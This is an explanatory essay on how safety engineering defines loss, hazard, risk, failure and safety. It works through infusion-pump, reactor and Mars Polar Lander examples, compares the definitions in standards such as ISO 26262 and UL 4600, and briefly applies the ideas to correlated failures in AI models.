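# How safety is defined for complex engineered systems, and what the definitions mean for AI

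## What do loss, hazard, risk and failure mean?

Safety engineering tries to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from killing or injuring people or destroying things they value. Its central problem is how to tell whether a complicated system is safe enough to use. That problem now comes up for driverless cars and AI models as well as for aircraft and chemical plants. The answers depend on a few terms, several of which have narrower meanings in engineering than in ordinary speech.

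A hospital infusion pump can illustrate loss, hazard, risk and failure. The pump moves a drug from a bag through a tube into the patient, at a rate that a nurse types in. It does this more precisely than a person can by hand, but it also goes wrong fairly often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, including some deaths (*Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, 2010). A report links an event to the use of a pump but doesn't establish that the pump was at fault. Manufacturers carried out 87 pump recalls over the same years.

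### From a broken part to a death

A loss is an outcome that destroys or damages something stakeholders value, and a stakeholder is anyone who can suffer a loss from the system, gain from it or be held responsible for it. The pump's stakeholders include the patient, the nurse, the hospital and the manufacturer. The loss they all worry about is the patient's death. An accident is an event that causes a loss. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT aeronautics professor Nancy Leveson (2011) counts property damage, pollution and mission failure as losses along with death and injury, so a wrecked pump could also be a loss if the stakeholders care enough about it.

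A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when conditions around it are bad enough. Here the hazard is drug flowing above the safe rate. In Leveson's formula, a hazard plus environmental conditions gives an accident. The excess flow might kill a frail patient whom nobody checks until morning, but do no harm to a sturdier one whose nurse is at the bedside and clamps the tube. Engineers call the harmless case an incident.

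Leveson's definition of a hazard excludes any state that the system has to be in to do its job. If a hazard were anything that could do harm, a pump working perfectly would be one, because it holds a drug that could kill and has a line into the patient. Under Leveson's definition, two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are a hazard, but an aircraft in the air is not. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Terminology* avoids the same problem by defining a hazard as anything that substantially raises risk without making an accident certain. The two definitions mostly agree about what counts as a hazard on a pump. They can differ about the surroundings, because the chapter allows for hazards that lie wholly in the environment, such as a storm in an aircraft's path, while Leveson requires a hazard to involve the system itself.

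A failure occurs when a system or part of it does not perform its required function. If the pump's battery dies while the pump is plugged into the wall, that is a failure but, for the moment, not a hazard. If a valve breaks and the drug runs freely into the patient, the failure has produced the hazard. The hazard can also arise with no broken part, because gravity alone can pull the drug through if someone hangs the pump much too high above the patient.

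Severity is how bad the loss is, in whatever units people have agreed on: deaths, serious injuries, money. Risk combines severity with probability. In *Definitions and Terminology* it is the expected value of harm, an idea the chapter traces to a paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a group of hospitals runs a million infusions a year, the flow goes above the safe rate in one infusion out of 10,000, and one such episode in 50 kills the patient. Then

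risk = 1/10,000 × 1/50 × 1 death = 2 deaths per million infusions,

or two deaths a year. Real harms don't always reduce to one number like this, and the chapter allows for a list instead, with deaths, injuries and property damage each on a separate line and no exchange rate between them.

A protective measure is anything that makes the hazard rarer, less likely to end in a loss, or less harmful when it does. Some pumps sound an alarm when they detect air or a blockage in the tube, and others alert the nurse when a setting is outside specified limits. If dose limits prevent nine in ten of the episodes above, the expected toll drops from two deaths a year to one every five years. The risk that remains is called the residual risk.

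That is only the part of the residual risk that can be calculated. The US Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) defines residual risk as the sum of the risk that managers have examined and accepted and the risk that nobody has identified, which can't be calculated. Protective measures also add to the unidentified risk. The FDA's 2014 guidance for manufacturers lists, among the causes of trouble with pumps, warnings so frequent that users ignore them and dose limits so ill-suited to the treatment that users work around them. The nine in ten in the example might therefore hold in the first month but not in the second year.

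### Where the system ends

So far "the system" has meant the box on its stand. More generally, a system is a set of things that work together on some task. The Air Force Safety Agency includes people and procedures in this set, as well as equipment and software. The system boundary separates the system from its environment. The analyst chooses where to draw the boundary, and the list of hazards depends on that choice.

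If the system boundary includes only the pump, the hazard has to change from "flow above the safe rate" to "flow above the programmed rate". The pump has no access to the rate that is safe for this patient with this drug, only to the rate the nurse typed in. The analysis then covers valves, motor, battery, sensors and code. If the boundary also includes the nurse, the pharmacy and the power supply, the hazard is again a drug entering the patient faster than the patient can safely take it, and there are many more ways for that to happen.

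| What happens | Boundary around the device | Boundary around device, nurse, pharmacy and power supply |
|---|---|---|
| A broken valve lets the drug run freely | Hazard | Hazard |
| The pharmacy sends a bag ten times too strong | No hazard: the pump delivers the right volume | Hazard: a tenfold overdose |
| The nurse enters a weight in pounds where the pump needs kilograms | No hazard: the flow matches the setting | Hazard: a dose about 2.2 times too large |
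| The power fails for longer than the battery lasts | Only the pump's response to losing power is in view | Hazard: a ward full of patients without their drugs |

The FDA gives the pounds-and-kilograms mistake as an example of what an unclear pump screen can lead to. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA defines the "infusion pump system" to include the tubing, the network, the user, the surroundings and the patient as well as the pump. One of the system hazards it names is "incorrect therapy", in which someone selects the wrong substance for delivery. That hazard would hardly appear on a list that covered only the pump itself. In *Infusion Pump Risk Reduction Strategies*, the FDA also advises hospitals to include pharmacy, nursing, information technology and housekeeping, among other departments, in the team that investigates pump problems.

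(The FDA's vocabulary is looser than the one used here. Its tables of pump hazards include "battery failure", which is a failure, and "traumatic injury", which is a loss. Terms vary this much between industries, and a reader comparing two hazard lists should check first whether they are lists of the same kind of thing.)

There is no correct boundary, and Leveson calls the choice arbitrary. Her practical rule is to include the conditions that the designer has some control over. By that rule, the manufacturer's analysis includes the screen and the valve but not how the pharmacy is run. Someone should also analyse the larger system, because the easiest remedy may be in a part that the manufacturer doesn't control. For example, if the pharmacy stocks a drug in only one strength, the nurse has one fewer number to get wrong.

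Where a part is used can also reverse what it has to do. In Leveson's example, an automatic door in a building should open whenever someone asks, in case of fire, but one on a train must stay shut while the train is moving. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, calls statements about the safety of a valve meaningless without information about where the valve will be used.

### Why engineers analyse hazards

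Although people care about the loss, safety work focuses on hazards, mainly because designers have more control over them. The designer of a pump can influence whether it delivers an overdose, but not the patient's age and illness or who is nearby, which determine whether the overdose kills. Leveson makes the same argument about a chemical plant. Its designers can't choose the wind on the day of a leak, or stop people from moving in next door over the following thirty years, so "uncontrolled release of chemicals" is a more useful target for them than "deaths among the neighbours".

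Engineers who work from hazards also don't have to foresee every accident. A clamp that stops free flow works whether the cause was a cracked valve, a damaged tube or a pump hung too high. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, compare this with lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting everything that might sink the ship. They are responding to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are impossible to foresee or prevent in systems with enough hidden interactions and tight enough links between parts.

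The lifeboat argument only works for hazards that somebody has thought of. Leveson concedes that no tool exists for finding hazards and that the job takes expertise and subjective judgement, but considers it usually not difficult. That seems right for infusion pumps, because many of them have been in use for a long time. It is harder to be confident of this for a kind of machine that nobody has operated before.

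### Missiles with no pilot to blame

Most of this vocabulary comes from the US military. Aircraft designers had long used a method they called fly-fix-fly, in which they flew an aircraft until something went wrong, fixed the problem, and flew again. The method suited low, slow aircraft best, according to the textbook chapter *The History of System Safety*. Losses were also heavy. From 1952 to 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died, according to Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003). The usual explanation was pilot error, but many flight engineers in industry doubted it and argued that safety had to be part of the design, like performance or structural strength. One of them, C. O. Miller, may have been the first to use the term "system safety", in a 1954 paper.

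Then came ballistic missiles, which have no pilots. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing, within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. Leveson quotes an Air Force manual on one silo, where the designers had calculated the elevator's counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface. They hadn't considered that in peacetime a crew would have to lower the missile again, still full of fuel. On the first attempt, the drive mechanism failed in the last five feet. Each designer on these projects was responsible for the reliability of a particular component, and problems between components went unnoticed. With nuclear weapons, no one could accept waiting for a first accident to learn from.

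The Air Force published its first specification for system safety in 1962, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon whose contracts required a formal safety programme. NASA adopted the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. A standard for the whole Department of Defense followed in 1969.

The case for system safety rests more on accident investigations, which traced a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management, than on accident rates. Air Force aircraft had more than ten serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s and fewer than two by the late 1980s, but much else about aircraft changed over that period. The Air Force Safety Agency offers a closer comparison between two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. The F-14, whose airframe had a formal system safety programme, had 5.77 accidents from material failure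 per 100,000 hours, while the F-4, which had no such programme, had 9.52. The agency adds that this proves nothing, since the F-14 was a newer design from a different contractor.

### What software changed

Engineers of the Minuteman era developed techniques such as the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Such techniques work well for parts that break or wear out. Tests can measure how often a valve fails, and if two valves fail independently, the chance of losing both at once is the product of two small probabilities. Nuclear engineers calculated very low accident probabilities this way, by assuming that barriers built on different physical principles would fail independently. Leveson points out that replacing the physical devices with software undermines that assumption. Software doesn't wear out, and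 a second copy of a program has the same mistakes as the first.

Often there is not even a mistake in the code. Leveson writes that in most accidents involving software, the software operates exactly as intended. One case happened at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer did as specified. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the cooling water was only beginning to increase, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. By Leveson's account no component failed. A search for parts that might break would have had nothing to find, whereas a search that began from the hazard, a reactor with catalyst in it and too little cooling,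 could have led someone to ask which instructions might produce it. (The remedy would have been cheap: open the water valve before the catalyst valve.)

The FDA describes a software fault in infusion pumps called "key bounce", in which one press of the zero key sometimes registered as two. A nurse who typed 10 could set the pump to a rate of 100. Nothing in the pump had worn out, and the flow matched the programmed rate.

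### Three blanks

The simplest definition of safety is freedom from harm, which Fairley, Pyster and Squires give in *System Safety*. No machine that puts a strong drug into a sick person can meet that definition, and the Air Force Safety Agency calls absolute safety impossible. In practice, safety engineers use a definition closer to freedom from losses that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, within a defined context of use.

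That sentence leaves three things for someone to specify. The first is which losses count. The patient's death does, but a day's delay in treatment or a spoiled bag of a scarce drug may count too. The second is how much risk of those losses is too much. A hospital and a patient's family may judge two deaths per million infusions very differently. The third is where the pump will be used and by whom. On a ward, trained nurses are nearby, but some of the same pumps go home with patients, where the FDA's list of things that can disconnect or damage them includes children, pets and vermin.

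## How do engineers define safety?

Engineering standards usually define safety in a line or two, but the definitions differ between standards. IEEE SA (2023), the standards body of the engineers' association IEEE, published a white paper about this problem in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly. Its committee found several definitions for many of the same terms and warned that engineers may misunderstand a definition they bring from one industry into another. Whether a machine counts as safe can depend on the definition. For example, an infusion pump that kills two patients per million infusions is safe under some published definitions and unsafe under others.

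### The main wordings

Some definitions are absolute. In a 1995 textbook, Leveson defines safety as "freedom from accidents or losses", which the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1998) quotes and criticises. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the successor to its 1969 standard, defines it as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to equipment, property or the environment.

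Other definitions contain a threshold. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly maintain *Safety aspects* (Guide 51) for the committees that write standards, so its wording appears in many other documents. The 1999 edition defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and the 2014 edition defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The later edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, so the new wording changes little. The guide is still in use, and IEC (2026) published a supplement to it on people and machines that work together.

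IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, uses the 1999 wording. The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, narrows it to unacceptable risk "to the outside". A pump that burns out its own motor and harms nothing else would be safe under that entry but not under MIL-STD-882E, which counts damage to equipment.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 to vehicle electronics. It defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". UL 4600, a newer standard for self-driving vehicles, defines a safe vehicle as one with "an acceptable post-mitigation risk at the item level", where the item is the whole vehicle with its supporting infrastructure. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen compare the two standards before proposing their own definitions.

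Leveson's wording has changed since 1995. The 2026 version of *Safety-III* defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable losses as identified by the system stakeholders".

| Definition | Safety is freedom from | Absolute or threshold | What engineers judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson in 1995 | Losses | Absolute | The whole system |
| MIL-STD-882E | Conditions that can cause losses | Absolute in the definition, a threshold in the procedure | Each hazard |
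| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Risk | Threshold | Each hazard |
| ISO 26262 | Risk | Threshold | Each hazard |
| UL 4600 | Risk | Threshold | The whole system |
| Leveson in 2026 | Losses | Threshold | The whole system |

### Absolute freedom and its replacements

Read literally, Leveson's 1995 definition makes safety depend on a system's track record. A new infusion pump would count as safe until it first harmed someone, but a hospital needs to know whether the pump is safe before then. MIL-STD-882E avoids this problem by counting conditions that can cause harm, even if they haven't yet done so. No infusion pump could meet that standard, though, because every pump has some of these conditions.

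The Department of Defense avoids this problem in the rest of the standard by using the term "acceptable risk", meaning risk that the designated authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". A contractor can therefore claim only that the right official has accepted every risk that remains on the list. That claim has some value, but anyone who had read only the standard's definition of safety would think it meant much more.

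A threshold lets an engineer call a machine safe before it has had any accidents, and even after it has had some. Under ISO/IEC's definition, a risk of two deaths per million infusions can count as safe if people accept it "in a given context based on the current values of society". The drawback is that most people don't understand "safe" to allow for those deaths. Both editions of the guide therefore advise standards committees to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

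The 2014 edition also tries to correct the public's understanding of "safe" by explaining that it means protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". This condition is weaker than the guide's own definition of safety, because unrecognised hazards also add to the risk.

The threshold can also change while the machine stays the same. ISO/IEC want committees to review the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. A pump without dose limits could have been safe when nobody knew how to build dose limits cheaply, and unsafe ten years later. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an IEC vocabulary entry for systems that store electrical energy, sets no level and includes a note that people should define intolerable risk case by case.

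UL 4600 also sets no acceptable risk levels or pass/fail criteria, according to UL, the organisation behind the standard. The acceptable level has to be specified in the vehicle's safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Koopman and Widen point out that whoever writes the safety case therefore decides what "safe" means. A company can then truthfully say that its vehicle is safe as UL 4600 uses the word, but listeners learn very little about the vehicle unless they ask for the risk level in the safety case.

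Leveson's 2026 wording sets a threshold on losses instead of on risk, and it can be read in two ways. Stakeholders might list the kinds of loss they won't accept. A patient's death would surely be on that list, so a pump that kills two patients per million infusions would not count as safe. Or stakeholders might decide how much loss they will accept, in which case the same pump could count as safe and the definition would be close to ISO/IEC's. Leveson mostly seems to mean the first. In this approach, engineers eliminate or control the hazards that lead to the listed losses, and a probabilistic definition of risk "is not emphasized".

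An engineer who works this way can claim to have looked for the ways each hazard could arise and designed against them. However, the definition gives no way to measure how much danger is left, or to tell whether one pump is twice as safe as another. Leveson probably wouldn't mind lacking such numbers, because she has called their accuracy for complex systems controversial, but a hospital choosing between two pumps might want them.

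### Definitions inside definitions

The short wordings also depend on how a standard defines the words inside them. In ISO 26262, by Koopman and Widen's summary, the chain runs as follows:

- Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.
- Unreasonable risk is risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".
- Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity.
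- Harm is physical injury to people.
- A hazard is a potential source of harm that results from malfunctioning behaviour.
- Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure, or behaviour that departs from the design intent.

Together, these lines define safety as the absence of unacceptable risk that people will be hurt because the vehicle's electronics failed or did something their designers didn't intend. This is much narrower than "absence of unreasonable risk" sounds on its own. It excludes damage to a parked car, and it covers fire, smoke and electric shock only when malfunctioning electronics directly cause them.

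The largest gap is at the bottom of the chain, where a hazard requires a malfunction. Koopman and Widen think ISO 26262 implicitly assumes that a system which perfectly carries out its design intent will be safe. The computer at the English chemical reactor did what its designers intended when it held the cooling water at a trickle, so by these definitions there was no malfunction and therefore no hazard. (ISO 26262 doesn't apply to chemical plants, but a car's software can also correctly implement a bad specification.) A companion standard, ISO 21448, fills part of the gap. It keeps the same definition of safety but also covers hazards caused by incomplete specifications and by technical limits, such as a sensor whose range is too short.

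ISO 26262 is still useful, because malfunctions hurt people and a carmaker that follows the standard can make a fairly precise claim about them. The public misunderstands that claim when it is presented as "the car is safe", without the standard's definitions.

### Two hundred small risks

Under MIL-STD-882E, Guide 51 and the usual practice for ISO 26262, engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk from each one, and reduce any risk that is too high. The system passes when every hazard on the list passes. Koopman and Widen find no explicit requirement in ISO 26262 to work out the risk of the vehicle as a whole.

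Suppose a system has 200 independent hazards. Each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a fatal accident, and the people responsible have decided to accept any hazard at that level. All 200 pass. But the chance of at least one fatal accident in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 200 × 1/1,000,000 = 2 in 10,000.

If the same people had set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the whole system, its risk would have been twice the limit, though no single hazard would have been responsible. The table of risk levels in MIL-STD-882E has the same problem. A hazard that could kill someone is "Catastrophic", a probability below about one in a million is "Improbable", and together they make a "Medium" risk. Two hundred such hazards are rated as 200 Medium risks, and the table gives no rating for their combined risk.

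The safety engineer P. L. Clemens (2000) described this trap, in which both the analyst and the manager conclude that the whole must be acceptable because each part is. Clemens also noticed that analysts can use it to cheat. Suppose a truck's front wheel could come off at highway speed and cause a fatal crash, and the risk is too high to accept. The analyst can replace that hazard with smaller ones, such as the threads on one wheel stud giving way. The other studs are designed to take the extra load, so the listed outcome is no longer a fatal crash and each entry looks acceptable. The truck is still as dangerous as it was, but the analysis looks more thorough because it is longer.

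Adding up the risks changes where the money should go as well. An analyst who goes hazard by hazard will work on whichever one is over the limit. For the total, it doesn't matter which risk shrinks, so Clemens recommends spending first where a dollar removes the most risk. Fixing two small hazards completely may be cheaper than trimming the largest one. (Legal requirements for particular hazards still have to come first.)

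Several organisations now consider total risk. UL 4600 highly recommends summing the risks for the whole vehicle. A UK government safety procedure has project teams estimate the risk from accidents "individually and in total". The second volume of NASA's system safety handbook (2014) builds on MIL-STD-882 but combines the individual risks into an analysis of the whole system, so that managers can see which contribute most. A claim based on the total is stronger than 200 separate claims. A whole-system limit should also stop the trick with the wheel studs from working, as long as the total includes crashes in which several studs fail together.

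The total, however, includes only the hazards that somebody listed. An analyst who stops after finding 50 of the 200 will report a risk of 0.5 in 10,000 and pass the system, while a more careful colleague fails it. Clemens makes a similar point about long and short lists, and advises analysts to describe their methods in enough detail for an outsider to judge how thorough they were. Adding the risks also means assuming that the hazards don't affect one another. NASA wants analysts to look for harmful interactions between subsystems, because it regards safety as a property of the whole system that is more than the sum of the parts.

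Ladkin found a more basic problem, using a model small enough to work out by hand. The model has a two-part system and an environment. Each part and the environment start at some setting and move at random, one step at a time, from 1 to 2 to 3. A loss happens when the first part is at 1, the second is at 2 and the environment is at 3. Leveson's 1995 textbook defined a hazard as a system state that leads inevitably to an accident when the environment is at its worst. Here the hazard is the state with the first part at 1 and the second at 2, because a loss happens if the environment then reaches 3. But the environment can reach 3 first. If the first part is at 1, the loss then happens as soon as the second part moves to 2, so the system was not in the hazardous state before the loss.

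The probability of a loss in this model is 49/162, or about 30 percent. Losses that occur through the hazard account for only about 6 of those percentage points. An engineer who correctly added up the risks from hazards would miss about four-fifths of the total probability of a loss.

Leveson's later wording, in which a hazard is a state that *can* lead to a loss, avoids the objection in one sense, because the system's starting state now counts as a hazard too. Ladkin had considered a similarly loose definition and saw that, in his model, it would make every state from which an accident was still possible a hazard. The word would then no longer single out the states that need special attention. The problem may be smaller in real systems, which give engineers more control than the model does, but the model is still a good reason not to equate a sum over hazards with the risk.

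### When nobody is sure of the risk

The risk-based definitions all treat safety as the opposite of risk, so only lower risk can make a system safer. The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson disputed this in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006). They argued that safety depends on the severity of the harm, its probability, and how uncertain people are about both. Möller's thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006) develops the same concept and calls the third factor epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about one's own knowledge.

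Two imaginary pumps show what the addition does. The first has been in use for years, and good records put its toll at two deaths per million infusions. The second is new. Its engineers think there is a 90 percent chance that it kills one patient per million infusions and a 10 percent chance that it has a flaw they have missed and kills 11. Its expected toll is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 deaths per million infusions.

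If risk is the expected value of harm, the two pumps are equally safe. Möller, Hansson and Peterson would call the new pump less safe, because its engineers know less about it.

For a single patient, the expected value already takes the uncertainty into account, as a defender of the simpler view could argue. Either pump gives that patient two chances in a million of dying. The expected value is less adequate for a group of hospitals that gives a million infusions a year. The group should expect about two deaths a year with the old pump. The new one will probably cause fewer, but it has a one-in-ten chance of causing about 11 a year until somebody finds the flaw. The hospitals also have a reason to test the new pump further that they don't have with the old one. A defender of the simpler view could include this information by reporting the whole range of possibilities instead of the average,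 but that would concede most of what the philosophers wanted.

Engineering practice supports them too, because engineers take precautions that would seem wasteful if safety were defined only by calculated risk. Hansson (2006) observes in *Safe Design* that designers try to lower the probabilities they have estimated and also protect against hazards for which no one can give a meaningful probability. The clamp that stops free flow in a pump makes sense even if nobody can say how often free flow would otherwise occur. NASA considers unknown and underrated risks the greatest threats, and recommends generous design margins and sound management against them. Its handbook also separates the total probability of losing a mission from the probability of losing it to known risks.

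The philosophers' definition has two drawbacks. It offers no obvious way to rank a pump known to kill three patients per million against one that kills two according to an uncertain estimate. It also makes safety depend partly on what people know, so a good test could make a pump safer without any change to the pump itself. Leveson, by contrast, argues that when years pass without an accident and people come to believe the risk has fallen, only their perception of the risk has changed.

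This disagreement is partly about words, since one could treat a pump's risk and confidence in the estimate of that risk as two separate things. But the hospital needs to know both, and the standard definitions of safety don't require an engineer who reports "two deaths per million" to say how confident they are in that figure. The omission is least serious for a component with a long record of use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the failure rate of such a component as a typical example of a probability that people can treat as known.

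### Safety as things going right

The definitions so far all describe safety as having less of something bad. In a 2014 book, the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel called the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong Safety-I. He proposed Safety-II, in which safety means that as many things as possible go right.

Under Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it, investigators would study the one infusion in 10,000 that runs above the safe rate and look for what failed. Under Safety-II, they would also study the other 9,999, on the theory that people do much the same things whether the outcome is good or bad. Some of those infusions went well because a nurse noticed an odd dose and phoned the pharmacy, a call that would not appear in any accident report. Hollnagel therefore sees people more as a source of flexibility than as a hazard, and considers variation in how they work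 unavoidable and often useful.

In *Safety-III*, Leveson replies harshly that "goes right" is too vague to define anything. Things go right when hospital patients enjoy their meals, but also when the hospital makes a higher profit by employing fewer nurses, which probably makes it less safe. More things going right also doesn't guarantee that fewer things go wrong. A chemical plant can meet its production quota every day while releasing more poison.

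Leveson also examines Hollnagel's claim that it matters more that things go right than that they don't go wrong. If "go right" means that no adverse event occurs, both halves of the claim mean the same thing, so the comparison is empty. If it means anything broader, the claim could imply that it matters more for a flight to be on time than not to crash.

Safety-II seems to fail as a definition of safety. A definition should allow someone to say that a productive, popular, profitable plant is unsafe, and a count of things that go right doesn't. Under Safety-II, an engineer could claim at most that the system usually works, which is also true of nearly every system that later has an accident.

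Leveson is less convincing about history. *Safety-III* says that purely reactive safety work has never existed and that prevention has been the main concern in every industry for the past 150 years. That is hard to reconcile with the fly-fix-fly method of the early aircraft designers, which Leveson's own field arose to replace. The designers surely took some precautions before each flight, so "purely reactive" may be unfair to them too, but Hollnagel's idea of Safety-I has some basis in history.

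The two also disagree about what can be learned from success. Hollnagel argues that accidents are too rare to learn much from, so safety workers should study ordinary work. Leveson agrees that accidents are rare, but argues that a long run without them shows only that a system copes with the conditions it has met so far, and tends to make people overconfident. Leveson recommends analysing hazards before they cause losses and learning what one can from the losses that still occur.

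They disagree less about how to treat people than the tone suggests. Leveson agrees that workers usually have good reasons for varying what they do, and wants designers to leave them room to handle the unexpected. The difference is that Leveson also wants designers to work out how far the nurse can depart from the procedure before the patient is in danger, and to build the pump so that the patient is unharmed even if the nurse goes that far.

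## Is a reliable system a safe one?

A system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable, and improving one property sometimes makes the other worse. Reliability is the probability that a system or part performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions. Making an infusion pump break down less often is an obvious way to make it safer, and reliability is a convenient target because engineers can measure it on a test bench and calculate it for a whole machine from figures for the parts. But Leveson thinks treating reliability as the same thing as safety is one of the most widespread mistakes in engineering.

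### Calculating reliability

If a machine is as likely to fail in one hour as in any other, its reliability over a time t is

R(t) = exp(−λt),

where λ is the failure rate. Suppose a pump fails once per 10,000 hours on average. The probability that it gets through a 24-hour infusion is exp(−0.0024), or 99.76 percent. The probability that it runs for a whole year (8,760 hours) without failing is exp(−0.876), or about 42 percent. Its mean time between failures is 10,000 hours, but only 37 percent of such pumps would run that long without a failure.

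The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which means that a working part is no more likely to fail in the next hour when it is old than when it is new. This assumption is fairly accurate for electronic parts in the middle of their lives, but inaccurate for bearings and batteries, because they wear out.

The formula also counts all failures alike, whether a pump stops and sounds an alarm or lets the drug run freely into the patient. It leaves out hazards that arise without any failure. In Leveson's example, a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes were reliable, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

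### A shutdown system with two channels

A hypothetical chemical reactor has an automatic system that shuts it down if it gets too hot. The system has two channels, each with its own thermometer and switch. When the reactor overheats, each channel has a 0.01 probability of failing to trip. In any month when nothing is wrong, each has a 0.01 probability of tripping. For now, we assume that the channels fail independently.

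If either channel can shut the reactor down, the system misses an overheating only when both channels fail:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

But it now takes only one faulty channel to cause a needless shutdown:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199.

If both channels must agree before the reactor shuts down, the two figures swap.

| Arrangement | Missed trips, per overheating | Needless trips, per month |
|---|---|---|
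| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

A manager who cares only about production would want both channels to agree, and the neighbours would want either one to be enough. Both arrangements use the same two channels, so no figure for the reliability of the parts could tell anyone which system is safer. (A third channel improves on the single channel in both respects, for people willing to pay for it.)

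Needless trips can still do harm. An operator who has seen several may be tempted to disconnect a channel. The reactor at least has a fairly safe state to fall back on, but an aircraft in flight has none, and a robotaxi that stops when unsure may stop somewhere dangerous.

### Failures that come together

The figure of 0.0001 depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that 10 percent of each channel's failures to trip have a cause that disables both channels. For example, a technician might calibrate both thermometers wrongly on the same morning. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.001, each channel has a 0.009 probability of failing by itself, and the probability of a missed trip is

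0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011.

That is about 11 times as high as before. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would only reduce it to about 0.0010. Even if 1 percent of failures were shared, missed trips would be twice as likely as simple multiplication would give.

Extra channels work best against random failures, in which a physical part breaks at an unpredictable time. They work badly against systematic failures, which come from a mistake in the specification, the design or a procedure and recur under the same conditions. If a nurse replaced a pump that had the "key bounce" fault with another of the same model, the new pump would have the same fault.

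Copies of one AI model share failures because they have identical weights, the numbers learned in training. An input that misleads one copy will probably mislead another. Models usually choose their words partly at random, though, so the copies' answers can differ, and a second copy will catch some of the first one's mistakes.

Using two different models should help more, but nobody can say in advance how much. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two computer scientists who specialise in critical systems, accept that diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones. But they see no feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently, partly because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They therefore call it simplistic to multiply two failure rates of one in 10,000 and claim a combined rate of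 one in 100 million.

### The Mars Polar Lander

Extra copies also don't prevent accidents in which every part meets its requirements. Leveson's main example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never sent a signal from the surface. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground and trigger the descent engines to shut down, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

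According to Leveson, the lander's legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software's engineers had understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so the software treated them as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's says the lander would have been 40 metres up at that point and would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, because the legs and the software both did what their requirements specified.

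The investigators agreed about the early engine shutdown but were less clear that the software had done its job. JPL managed the mission, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses "little doubt" about the shutdown, though the lander transmitted no data during its descent and the board couldn't rule out other causes. The report also states that the software "did not behave in the manner intended". According to Dr. Dobb's, the designers knew about the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but the requirement didn't specifically describe them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that neither the software specification nor the test plans called for verifying that the software was immune to such signals.

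Whether the software failed depends on the definition of failure. Leveson defines it by a component's specified requirements, and the software probably met its written specification. Bloomfield and Rushby also count departures from what people implicitly expected, so by their definition it did fail. Leveson's practical conclusion holds under either definition. A second computer with the same software would have shut off the engines at the same moment.

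The lander also shows that listing a hazard isn't enough. After another Mars spacecraft was lost that September, JPL had more than 50 senior experts work through what could go wrong with the landing. Their fault tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns, so they did not pursue it. According to NASA, engineers had also corrected some wiring after a full test of the legs without repeating the test.

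### Protective functions have to be reliable

Specialists in functional safety can accept all of this and still insist on reliability, because a shutdown system that fails when the reactor overheats protects nobody. Their general standard, IEC 61508, gives each protective function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how much it must reduce the risk. For functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the levels are as follows.

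| Level | Probability of dangerous failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

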